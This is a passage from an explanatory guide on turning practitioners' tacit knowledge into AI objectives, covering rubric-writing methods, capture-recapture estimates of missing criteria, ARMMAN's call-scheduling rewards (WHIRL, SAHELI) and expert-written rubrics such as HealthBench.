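3. The team then offers categories, such as this season and five years from now. It also goes through the groups the system will affect, including those who never use it, and asks what could go wrong for each.
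4. People take turns to read out one item at a time until nothing is left. The team merges duplicates but keeps everything else.
5. Everyone ticks the items on the combined list that matter, privately. The team includes two or three plausible items that nobody suggested. If these attract as many ticks as the rest, people are ticking without thinking.
6. The team looks for answers that meet every item on the list and still look wrong to a practitioner.

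The last step can uncover considerations that no question would bring to mind. Suppose the list for Esther's service covers yield, storage and labour. A system could satisfy all three by telling the widow to plant only hybrid maize, borrow money for a metal silo and hire two people to weed. Esther would object at once, because the widow will owe money for an empty silo if the rains fail. Nobody had mentioned debt, since none of Esther's advice had involved a loan.

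### Letting a model search for bad answers that pass

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a method for writing rubrics that works with any language model. The method drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It adds criteria from the unused drafts and for any task requirements the rubric misses, then runs two kinds of probe.

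In negative probing, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric may fail to penalise, and a separate reviewer model lists the defects without seeing the rubric. In completeness probing, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need. Another model call turns the relevant defects and omissions into new criteria. Finally, the method removes criteria that weak models pass more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

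To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used them to rank answers from eight models, then compared that ranking with the one produced using experts' rubrics. The tasks came from finance, law, consulting, physics, health and everyday consumer questions. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

| After this stage | Criteria per task | Correlation with experts' rubrics |
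|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of five drafts | 21 | 0.364 |
| Adding criteria from unused drafts and the task | 25 | 0.362 |
| Adding defects found by negative probing | 28 | 0.388 |
| Adding omissions found by completeness probing | 31 | 0.395 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 27 | 0.408 |
| A second round of all these additions and removals | 32 | 0.428 |

Deliberately bad answers helped more than compliant ones, although completeness probing was done second and may therefore have had less left to find. The final figure was higher than the best rival method's 0.393 but shows only moderate agreement. The rubrics were also useful for training. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 0.739 against physicians' criteria when trained on Rubricon's rubrics for health questions, compared with 0.708 when trained on the rival's.

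Adding criteria did not always help. In a task about a friend whose throat was swelling after eating peanuts, adding four criteria from the unused drafts lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.42, and removing weak ones raised it to 0.93. Correlations based on only eight answers are unstable, but a team should still test each new criterion before keeping it.

The reviewer is the weak point for a team that wants tacit knowledge. A language model may well notice that an answer doesn't mention an ambulance, but it will probably miss something that only people in one district know. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics. A team could go further by having the model write the compliant answers and asking Esther to review them without showing her the criteria.

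It is safer to ask a second practitioner whether every good answer would need what Esther found missing than to have her simply write a model answer for comparison. When Tkachenko and colleagues used experts' reference answers to find flaws, the method turned incidental details into requirements, which would penalise other good answers.

### Estimating how much is left to find

If two panels list considerations separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many considerations there are in total, including those neither panel listed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a second catch contains many marked fish, the first probably included a large share of the population. For considerations, the estimated total is the length of the first list times the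 length of the second, divided by the number of items they share.

In an invented example, one panel of health workers names 20 considerations and another names 15.

| Shared | Different considerations found | Estimated total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 | 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 | 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50 | 21 |

In the first row, the first panel named 12 of the second panel's 15 items, or 80 per cent. If its 20 items are also 80 per cent of all the considerations, there are 25 in total. The team in the second row has found more considerations but has far more left to find than the team in the first.

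The calculation assumes that an item named by one panel is no more likely than any other to be named by the second. This assumption fails when the panels think alike. Suppose there are 50 considerations, 25 obvious and 25 obscure, and each panel names 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 25 items. On average the lists share 16 obvious items and one obscure one, so the estimated total is 25 × 25 ÷ 17, or about 37. The team has found 33 and concludes that about 4 are missing, when 17 are. The estimate is too low because most of the overlap comes from items that were obvious to both panels, not from a thorough search.

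The error is worse when neither panel could have named an item. Two panels of nurses may produce the results in the first row of the table while mothers know another 15 considerations that the nurses don't. The estimate of 25 then covers only what nurses know.

The estimate can also be too high. If one panel consists of nurses and the other of mothers, their lists may share few items because each group knows different things. Counting "long waits" and "queues" as separate items has the same effect. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small, since one more shared item in the second row would lower it from 50 to 43.

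When the panels are similar, a high estimate of what is still missing is a good reason to keep looking, but even a low estimate is a reason to bring in a different kind of person before stopping.

A team that holds interviews one after another can use a simpler check. If the latest round produced 20 considerations and 2 of them were new, the next consideration has roughly a 10 per cent chance of being new. Spangher and colleagues use this chance, which they call μ, to estimate how much undiscovered criteria could improve a model's predictions. If the last round improved the predictions by G, they estimate that the remaining gain is at most G × μ ÷ (1 − μ), assuming that people or programs tend to find the most useful criteria first. With a gain of 0.009 and μ of 0.1, further searching would add at most 0.001. They tested the formula by cutting seven searches short at 30 points, and the later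 gains always stayed within the limit.

### Measuring what criteria cannot express

Some of what practitioners know may be missing from the list because nobody can put it into words. Spangher and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure how much people's shared judgements go beyond written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. Depending on the task, the judgements came from gatekeepers accepting or rejecting a text, such as a research paper or patent, from experts picking the best texts, or from readers voting.

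For each task, they compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred. The first used only programs, which can count paragraphs or check whether code runs. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a model trained on the texts and people's preferences, with the criteria's scores as extra information. The difference between the second and third is the articulability gap. They call the difference between the first and second the verifiability gap, which is what people can say but a program cannot check.

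The score is the chance that a method ranks a preferred text above one that was not preferred, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the trained model scored 0.792. The programs and criteria therefore achieved 57 per cent of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292), leaving a gap of 43 per cent.

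The gaps were largest in creative writing and peer review, at 34 to 39 per cent of the predictable preference. They ranged from 8 to 26 per cent in mathematics and from 8 to 28 per cent in coding. Spangher and colleagues also say that criteria can capture at least 85 per cent of preference in mathematics and coding, which cannot be true of every task. Programs alone captured between 13 and 80 per cent across tasks. On a mathematics question site, checks for correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner accepted, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument predicted it better.

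The gap also varied with how people made the judgement. Criteria captured 64 per cent of what was predictable about paper prizes, 61 per cent about acceptance and 58 per cent about citations. Experts' lists of the best stories showed no gap. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people were involved in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46).

Two annotators then read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to define them further. Adding them as criteria closed very little of the gap.

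### Whether the gaps are real

A gap could simply mean that the criteria were poor or that the trained model had cheated. Spangher and colleagues tested several such explanations.

| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| They had too few criteria | For story votes, going from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and it levelled off near 0.668 |
| A better model would apply the criteria better | The best they could project would add at most 0.031 |
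| They combined the criteria badly | Six other ways of combining them made no difference |
| The trained model had seen the texts before | On five tasks, the gap was about the same for texts written after its original training data ended |
| Groups within a field have opposite tastes | Separate predictions for each group did not close the gap in eight tasks |
| The trained model used clues unrelated to quality | Removing them lowered its score for story votes from 0.79 towards 0.73, which is still above 0.668 |

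The last row shows that part of the original gap had nothing to do with taste. The rest is harder to explain away, but an experienced editor might still close some of it in an afternoon, because no expert wrote a rubric for the study. The criteria came from a language model or from a bank of 53,413 criteria that people had written for other purposes. Methods that all rely on language models may overlook the same things, just as two panels of nurses would, and the estimate of what remains to be found would then be too low.

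Even a real gap shows only that one trained model predicted something that one set of criteria did not, so Spangher and colleagues do not call the gap tacit knowledge.

The judgements also come from records of what people did, which avoids the tidy reasons people give an interviewer but brings in other influences. For example, citations partly measure attention, and a programmer may accept code because it suits this month's priorities.

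The seven fields do not include teaching, agricultural extension or public health. The material in all seven is text, whereas Esther's advice depended on dust in a grain store. The size of the gap in her work is unknown.

### What happens when criteria make the choice

A gap matters in practice if it changes which answer a system picks. Spangher and colleagues looked at 16 tasks in which people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to the same question. In 13 of them, the trained model picked the human favourite more often than the criteria did. When the two disagreed about which paper would be cited most, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about which mathematics answer had been accepted, it was right only 1.4 times as often.

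A small gap did not guarantee good choices. The gap was smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for votes on mathematics answers, but choosing by criteria led to a greater loss for accepted answers. When the candidates are close, a minor omission from the criteria can change which one is chosen.

They then had language models write 18 answers to each prompt and added human ones. The answer the trained model ranked highest came, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking. The answer the criteria ranked highest came at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. A random pick would average about the 50th in either ranking. So an answer chosen by taste tended to meet the criteria better than an answer chosen by the criteria suited taste. For a story about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene full of dialogue with rising tension and a payoff,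 while the trained model favoured a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice.

Part of this asymmetry follows from the design, because the trained model had access to the criteria's scores, but the criteria were applied without access to its preferences. No person judged the new answers, so both rankings could be wrong. Spangher and colleagues warn that training on criteria would push a model further from unstated preferences, but they did not train a model to test this.

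### When to leave a judgement with people

Spangher and colleagues think that written instructions and rubrics are probably enough when the gap is small. They advise more caution when it is large, citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that an incomplete objective can do harm. They suggest leaving people to make the judgements that no method of learning can recover, though they call this advice speculative.

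A model trained on past decisions caught some of what the criteria missed, so a team might prefer to train one. But this usually takes thousands of decisions, and the model will learn irrelevant clues along with good judgement. Spangher and colleagues had to control for 43 to 57 such clues for each outcome in the peer-review tasks. A district health office has neither the data nor the staff to do this.

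The team can run a much smaller test. Suppose two extension workers separately choose the better answer in each of 50 pairs. They agree on 40 pairs, compared with about 25 if they were guessing. Applying the written criteria gives the same choice in 30 of those 40. The team then asks the workers about the other 10. In seven cases they can explain what the criteria missed, so the team adds it and tests the new list on fresh pairs. In the last three, both workers are sure of their choice but cannot say why. The team could consider leaving cases like these to a person. The 10 pairs on which the workers disagreed are a separate problem, because there is no shared judgement for the criteria to capture.

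The case for leaving a decision to a person is strongest when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. It is also strong when the standard keeps changing. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch give the example of a genuine love letter, which nobody can write by a fixed rule because people keep changing what counts as one. Sometimes it also matters who decides. Parents may accept that their child should repeat a year if the teacher who knows her decides it, but reject the same decision from an AI system.

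A team can often divide the task between the system and the practitioner. The historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes thin rules, which specify everything, from thick rules, which need experience to apply. A system can work out how much fertiliser a field needs, while Esther decides whether this family should buy any.

Being unable to explain a judgement does not make it right, however. Forecasts should still usually be made with a formula when good records are available. People applying a thick rule can also be very inconsistent. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Adding rules did not solve this, but having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement.

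## Turning practitioners' goals into a reward function

Once a team knows what its objective leaves out, an engineer has to express each missing consideration in a form the system can use. Mistakes here can lose much of what practitioners said. For example, a health worker may ask a system to favour the mothers at highest risk, and an engineer may write a reward that seems to do so but leaves most of those mothers with no chance of a phone call.

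### The forms a consideration can take

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, classify ways to incorporate expert feedback into systems that learn from labelled examples. In one of their cases, a public official says that a project proposal should be more likely to get funding if it serves a larger population. An engineer can add labelled examples that follow this rule, penalise the model during training when it breaks the rule, or allow only models that cannot break it. The resulting systems can differ, because a penalised model may still break the rule if doing so improves its accuracy enough elsewhere.

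They also distinguish general comments from comments on particular cases. Collecting general comments may require workshops, and experts often cannot state them precisely enough for an engineer to use. Particular cases are easier to judge, but a lawyer or an official rarely has time to label thousands. If a lawyer has only a general sense of what a model should not do, an engineer could show her pairs of cases and work out a rule from her answers.

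Systems that plan or allocate resources allow a few more options. The table uses invented examples from Esther's extension service.

| Form | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Record whether each farm has a sealed grain store | The practitioner relies on something the system cannot observe |
| Added reward term | Subtract the maize that weevils will probably eat | The team can measure the consideration and would accept some loss of it for gains elsewhere |
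| Constraint | Never advise a crop that needs more weeding than the household can do | No gain elsewhere would make up for breaking the limit |
| Demonstration | Train on 500 of Esther's past recommendations | The practitioner decides well but cannot state her rule |
| Directive about groups | "Move visits from large farms to farms under one hectare" | The practitioner can see that the overall pattern is wrong but cannot judge thousands of cases |

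A team will often need more than one of these. For example, a reward term for weevil damage has no effect until somebody records which farms have sealed stores.

### A model for scheduling phone calls

ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, has worked with AI researchers on this problem for years. It sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers by phone. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of these women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22 per cent drop out within three months. ARMMAN's health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening, answer questions and sort out practical problems. There are far more women than the health workers can call, so ARMMAN has to choose whom to call each week.

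The researchers modelled this choice as a restless bandit problem. In the original bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, a gambler has to decide which of several machines to play. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them, just as a mother may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls her.

Each week, the model counts a woman as engaging if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each woman who is engaging and 0 for each who is not. The system also needs the probability that each woman will be engaging next week in four cases: if she is engaging now or not, with and without a call. It estimates these probabilities from past listening records and details such as her age, income and education.

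Computing the exact best schedule for thousands of women would take far too long, so the system uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Each woman's index is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. The more a call would help, the higher the index. The system calls the women with the highest indices until it runs out of calls.

In a simplified version that looks only one week ahead, the index is the gain in a woman's chance of listening multiplied by the reward for her listening.

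| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | With a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, low risk | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Meena, high risk | 20% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Lata, high risk | 20% | 25% | 0.05 |

If the reward is 1 for every listener and only one call can be made, Asha gets it. When the reward is the same for every listener, calls go to the women who are easiest to persuade.

In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), ARMMAN's staff identified a problem with the system. It was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications in pregnancy. Lower-risk mothers have other resources and people to turn to, so it matters less whether they listen to the calls. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, low income and not owning a phone,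 and has found that the score is closely related to health outcomes. Many of the calls were going to women who scored 0 or 1.

### Learning a reward from a directive

Jain and colleagues developed WHIRL to deal with this. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so it infers the reward from an expert's decisions.

Suppose an experienced manager gives the one call to Meena instead of Asha. If the manager chose well, the reward for Meena's listening multiplied by 0.25 must be more than Asha's 0.30, so Meena's reward must be above 1.2. But 1.3 and 100 both fit, and they could lead to very different choices about other women. Rewards of zero for both women would also fit, because every choice would then be equally good. The method therefore needs many decisions and a way to choose among the rewards that fit. WHIRL looks for the rewards that make the expert's schedules most probable.

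Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning could not handle ARMMAN's programme because they consider every combination of women listening and not listening, and each extra woman doubles the number. In Jain and colleagues' tests, two such methods became unusable with more than six people. WHIRL calculates each woman's index separately, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of women.

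A manager also cannot write out a model schedule for thousands of women, so WHIRL starts with a directive about groups.

1. The manager sees which kinds of women received calls over the past ten weeks, for example by income, education, language and phone ownership. She responds with a directive, such as "Move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to 2 and 3".
2. An algorithm goes through the old schedule week by week. It takes calls from women in groups 0 and 1 and gives them to women in groups 2 and 3 who had no call that week, pairing them at random. It can repeat this to produce several rewritten schedules.
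3. WHIRL starts with a reward of zero for everyone and works out whom it would call. It then adjusts each woman's rewards so that the rewritten schedules become more likely, and repeats this until the rewards settle.
4. The system simulates the next ten weeks with the old and new rewards, and shows the manager how calls and listening would change for each group.
5. If she approves, ARMMAN would use the new rewards to plan the calls that follow. If not, she gives another directive.

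The rewritten schedules are used in place of an expert's decisions, although no expert chose those particular women. The algorithm moves calls at random because the directive gives no reason to prefer one high-risk woman to another, but the manager may have a reason she did not think to mention.

### What the simulations found

Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL in simulations, using records from 2,127 women in Mumbai and a budget of 71 calls a week. The full dataset had 7,668 women, but ARMMAN does not call those who already listen often. The directive about risk moved many calls to the high-risk groups, who then listened more in the simulations. Lower-risk women received fewer calls and listened less.

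The same directive is harder to write as a reward by hand than an engineer might think. Jain and colleagues tested a hand-written version that gave each low-risk woman a reward of 0.3 whether she listened or not, so that the system would gain nothing by calling her. High-risk women kept the original rewards of 1 and 0. Under this version, 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever receiving a call, compared with 7 under WHIRL's rewards.

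The three invented women suggest why. The hand-made reward removes Asha from the queue but leaves Meena ahead of Lata, because Meena's gain is still 0.25 and Lata's is still 0.05. Lata waits behind every high-risk woman who responds better to a call. WHIRL learns from schedules that spread calls at random among high-risk women, so it can give Lata a turn. At 71 calls a week, the ten weeks allowed 710 calls, which was in principle enough for everyone in her position.

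Whether Lata should get a turn is a separate question, because a call would make little difference to whether she listens. Jain and colleagues say they wanted to spread calls evenly among the women who needed them most, but the manager asked only for calls to be moved between groups. A manager who saw only each group's total could approve the hand-made reward without realising that most high-risk women would never receive a call. The forecast should therefore also show how many women in the favoured group would get no calls. The hand-made reward was also simple, and an engineer might have improved it by guaranteeing a minimum, such as one call for every high-risk woman.

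Jain and colleagues also tried more complicated directives. The table shows how calls and listening changed for the women each directive favoured.

| Directive | Calls | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Move at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk women | +18% | +0.3% |
| Move calls from Marathi speakers who had just listened to speakers of other languages who had not | +16% for speakers of other languages | +0.4% |
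| Move calls from educated women with their own phones to less educated women who use a relative's | +25% for less educated women; +54% for women without their own phone | +0.4%; +1% |
| Move calls to the women whose listening a call would change most | +260% | +11% |

Most of the gains in listening were small, partly because 71 calls reach only about 3 per cent of the women each week. The last directive did better because it chose women by how much a call would help, which is unrelated to their risk.

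The learned rewards can also depart from a directive. ARMMAN's messages repeat some of their content, so a mother who misses one may hear the same advice later. One test therefore tracked which of the last three weeks' messages each woman had heard. As directed, the system moved calls to women who had missed the latest message and at least one of the two before it. But it also made more calls to women who had missed only the latest message, although the directive said to move calls away from them. Jain and colleagues think this happened because these women would join one of the favoured groups if they missed another message. That may be a sensible reason to call them, but it is the manager's decision, and she can make it only if the forecast shows the extra calls.

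All these results come from simulations based on estimated probabilities. ARMMAN had not deployed WHIRL when the paper came out, and Jain and colleagues said more managers in different states needed to test it first. The forecast is their main safeguard against a bad directive. It shows who would receive calls and who would listen, but not whether anyone's health would improve.

### Writing a reward from a plain sentence

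A manager could also describe her goal in ordinary language and have a language model write the reward function. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulations based on ARMMAN's data.

Their system gives Google's Gemini Pro the goal and a list of facts recorded about each woman, such as her age bracket, languages and income. Gemini writes two possible reward functions, each a single line of code. The system trains a calling policy on each, simulates the results, and reports how much of the listening came from each group of women. Gemini then picks the function whose results best match the goal and uses it as an example for another attempt.

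To score the system, Behari and colleagues wrote 16 goals and their own reward function for each. A score of 0 means the system did no better than calling women at random, and 1 means it did as well as a policy trained on the researchers' function. The default reward in the table is the original 1 or 0. The last column shows the share of facts used by Gemini that also appeared in the researchers' function.

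| Goal: slightly favour... | Default reward | Gemini's first attempt | After revision | Facts in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the oldest women | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 54% |
| Hindi speakers | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 87% |
| women with little education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 45% |
| women without their own phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 11% |
| women with technical trouble reaching a phone | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 6% |
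| Average of all 16 goals | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 62% |

Gemini's rewards clearly beat the default. But for the two goals about phones, Gemini scored above 0.9 while mostly using different facts than the researchers used. For the goal about women with technical trouble, the researchers' function favoured those who used a husband's or family's phone. One of Gemini's functions also favoured women who could not read and women who preferred evening calls. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have found facts that correlate with the right ones. If so, the same reward could fail in a district where that correlation does not hold.

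The researchers' own functions are also open to question. For "the oldest women", their function favours those aged 51 to 60, though pregnancy is very rare at that age. For women who work early in the morning and late at night, it favours those who want calls from 8:30 to 10:30 am or from 12:30 to 3:30 pm. Every goal is to favour a group "slightly", yet the researchers' functions give 21 times as much for a listener in the favoured group (2.1) as for any other (0.1). One of Gemini's functions for the oldest women gave 1.2 and 1, which seems closer to what most people would mean by "slightly". Behari and colleagues published a sample prompt that included a worked example with the researchers' weights, so Gemini did not have to find suitable numbers from scratch.

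Behari and colleagues say they worked with ARMMAN to choose realistic goals, but a high score shows only that the system agreed with the researchers' interpretation of a goal. A better test would be to show health workers two simulated schedules, without saying which reward produced each, and ask which one they meant.

A manager can check a one-line function more easily than WHIRL's separate rewards for thousands of women. But a function that gives everyone in a group the same reward could repeat the hand-made one's problem and leave out women like Lata. The scores would not show this, because they do not include how many women never receive a call. Behari and colleagues tested only English prompts. They expect that in any real use, health experts would check the results for each group and step in when a goal was unclear.

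In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the repeated simulations, which take a lot of computing power. Privacy rules may also stop a non-profit from using a large commercial model, and smaller models are worse at revising their own work. Kim and colleagues instead trained a model in advance on pairs of reward functions, each with a judgement of which one better matched the stated goal.

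These judgements are unreliable because a reward function can be judged properly only by the schedule it produces. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each judgement may be wrong by a certain amount. If the judge thinks the first function is better with probability *q*, training allows for a true probability as far away as √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)), where ρ is a number the developers choose. With ρ at 0.1, the true probability behind a judgement of 60 per cent could be as low as about 45 per cent, so the other function might be better. A judgement of 95 per cent would fall only to 88. The model therefore learns less from close calls. In simulations on ARMMAN's data, this method did about as well as Behari and colleagues' system and needed much less computation. But another language model made the judgements, so the method allows for the judge's uncertainty without drawing on practitioners' knowledge.

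Asking for a single reward function may also settle trade-offs too early. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a related system, the Social Choice Language Model, which proposes a set of reward functions for a stated preference. Someone then has to choose among them, which often means deciding how much one group should lose for another to gain.

### What ARMMAN put into use

ARMMAN's working system, SAHELI, went into use in April 2022. Verma and colleagues report that it had benefited more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in 2025. The reward they describe is still the original 1 or 0, and they mention the Decision-Language Model only as later research. They do not indicate that the deployed reward ever accounted for the staff's concern about risk.

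SAHELI did well at what it rewarded. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, researchers compared calls chosen by the restless bandit with calls made in rotation and with no calls. They measured how far listening fell below its starting level each week and added up the weekly drops. The total drop was 32 per cent smaller with the restless bandit than with no calls. Calls in rotation reduced it by only 5 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The evidence that the restless bandit beat rotation is weaker (p = 0.098). According to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the restless bandit chose an average of 225 women a week.

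A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of estimating each woman's probabilities. One trained the model to predict listening as accurately as possible, and the other, called decision-focused learning, trained it to make predictions that led to better choices of whom to call. Both groups received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Accurate prediction reduced the loss of listeners by 10 per cent and decision-focused learning by 31 per cent. Because the reward was the same in both groups, the comparison does not show whether the right mothers received calls.

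These trials also judged SAHELI by listening, which it was built to increase. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) points out that researchers had always measured its performance this way. A further study, with 34,453 women, therefore looked at health behaviour. Interviewers phoned women three months after their due dates, including both women who had received a call and similar women in a control group whom the system would have selected for one. The interviewers did not know which group each woman was in. They completed 1,554 interviews, about half of those they attempted.

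| Question | Average score without a call | With a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you taking iron tablets after delivery? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Are you taking calcium tablets after delivery? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| What was the baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the result for iron misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The interviews covered various health topics, and with many questions tested, a few may show a difference by chance. The answers on tablets were also self-reported by phone. Still, the results are some evidence that the calls did more than increase listening. They do not show whether high-risk women benefited more than others, which would be the reason to change the reward.

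### How staff knowledge entered the system

The staff affected SAHELI mainly through decisions that came before the reward. For *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (2023), Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues spent three months in Mumbai in 2022 with callers, programme staff and developers. They changed the organisations' names, but one of the researchers works at ARMMAN and the details closely match SAHELI.

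The non-profit first compared live calls, text messages, and texts followed by calls to women who still did not listen more. It chose live calls because they worked best, even though they cost the most. It also set the 30-second rule for who counts as engaging. The developers worked with the non-profit on how many calls to make and how often to call the same woman again.

Messages last one to two minutes, but under the 30-second rule, a woman who hangs up halfway through one message counts the same as a woman who hears every message to the end. SAHELI's reward therefore doesn't increase if the first woman hears more. A caller might know that the most important advice comes at the end of a message, and a team could ask about this before it settles on the definition.

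Verma and colleagues say that ARMMAN had to be equally involved in checking SAHELI's outputs, and that problems they found together led to better documentation and clearer test goals. Ismail and colleagues found that deciding who should benefit and when to call remained difficult even after the system was running. They recommend continual discussion among everyone involved.

ARMMAN could now test the staff's view of risk by randomly assigning women to schedules based on either the original reward or rewards learned from a manager's directive, with the same number of calls for each group. Interviewers would then ask the women about their health behaviour and compare the two groups' answers within each risk score. If high-risk women gained more than low-risk women lost, ARMMAN would have good evidence for changing the reward. If calls made little difference to high-risk women, the staff might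 still be right about who needs help, but they would have to offer those women something other than a phone call.

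## Turning practitioners' judgement into rubrics for language models

SAHELI's reward was easy to count because each woman either listened for 30 seconds or did not. A language model that advises farmers or tutors children produces text, which has no such simple measure, so developers often score it with a rubric. Practitioners can write the rubric's criteria themselves or with developers, or a model can extract them from practitioners' existing comments and grades.

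### How a rubric becomes a training signal

Each criterion in a rubric is worth a number of points, called its weight. A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scoring formula. It divides the total weight of the criteria the answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria, so an answer that meets every criterion scores 1.

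In an invented example, a farmer writes that her maize leaves are turning yellow, and the model in training writes four different answers.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to tell a lack of nitrogen from insect damage | 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gives a safe dose of fertiliser | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Names a product on sale in the district | 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
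| Uses words the farmer would use | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A common training method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average score, here 0.5, from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, here 0.21. A gets about +1.4, C about −1.4, and B and D get 0. The method then adjusts the model so that it becomes slightly more likely to write answers like A and less likely to write answers like C, and repeats this over thousands of questions.

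B and D count as equally good, although B never helps the farmer find out what is wrong and D gives no dose. If Esther thinks one of these omissions is much worse, the points are wrong.

Partial credit matters for training. If an answer had to meet all four criteria to score anything, all four answers would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens. If a model succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers per question, all eight will fail on 43 per cent of questions, which are the ones where it most needs to improve.

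### Doctors who wrote criteria for each conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known set of criteria written by practitioners. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for individual health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. These figures work out to about 185 criteria per physician.

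A doctor can be exact when she has a specific case in front of her, which is also why the critical decision method uses real incidents. For a baby with a fever, she might write the criterion "tells the parent to go to hospital tonight", which a grader can check.

A criterion written for one patient is no use for the next, and few organisations could pay for thousands of them. HealthBench also has 34 general criteria for critical matters such as emergency referrals. Several physicians validated these, and they cover 3,671 of the conversations. A small team could start with a short list like this and write extra criteria only for its most difficult cases.

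A language model generated most of the conversations, so the physicians could respond only to details the model had included. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, draws its 2,500 cases from real clinical practice and has 30 criteria for each. In HealthBench, points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another, whereas *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of the 30. An answer could still pass that threshold and fail the one criterion essential to the patient's safety.

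A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses questions that clinicians asked a model. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, and that physicians' written answers scored only 0.437. The physicians may have missed things that their colleagues thought essential. They may also have written briefly, while the rubric rewarded completeness. Length can affect automated grading, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the official score adjusts for it.

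Any team can run the same test by having good practitioners answer 20 cases and grading their answers with the rubric. If the answers score badly, the team should ask the practitioners whether they forgot something or whether the rubric demands things nobody needs.

*MDIA* also found a fault in the reference code for running the test. The code passed only the user's last message to the model, leaving out earlier details that the criteria depended on. If a model seems to ignore a patient's kidney disease, a team should first check that the model's input mentioned it.

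Teaching has no agreed definition of a good answer. Google developed LearnLM, a family of models for education, with advice from teachers, and its developers explained in 2024 that they did not want to commit the model to one view of good teaching. They trained it to follow written instructions about how to teach, so a school that wants hints before answers can ask for them, and a grader can check the reply against the school's own instructions. This allows for differences between schools, but it works only where teachers can state what they want.

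### Experts and developers in the same room

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a team at an American university for 12 weeks in 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The domain experts were mostly consultants at the university's teaching centre, who normally give this advice in person.

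The developers first drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of nine hours of expert time. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's replies with the grader's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves.

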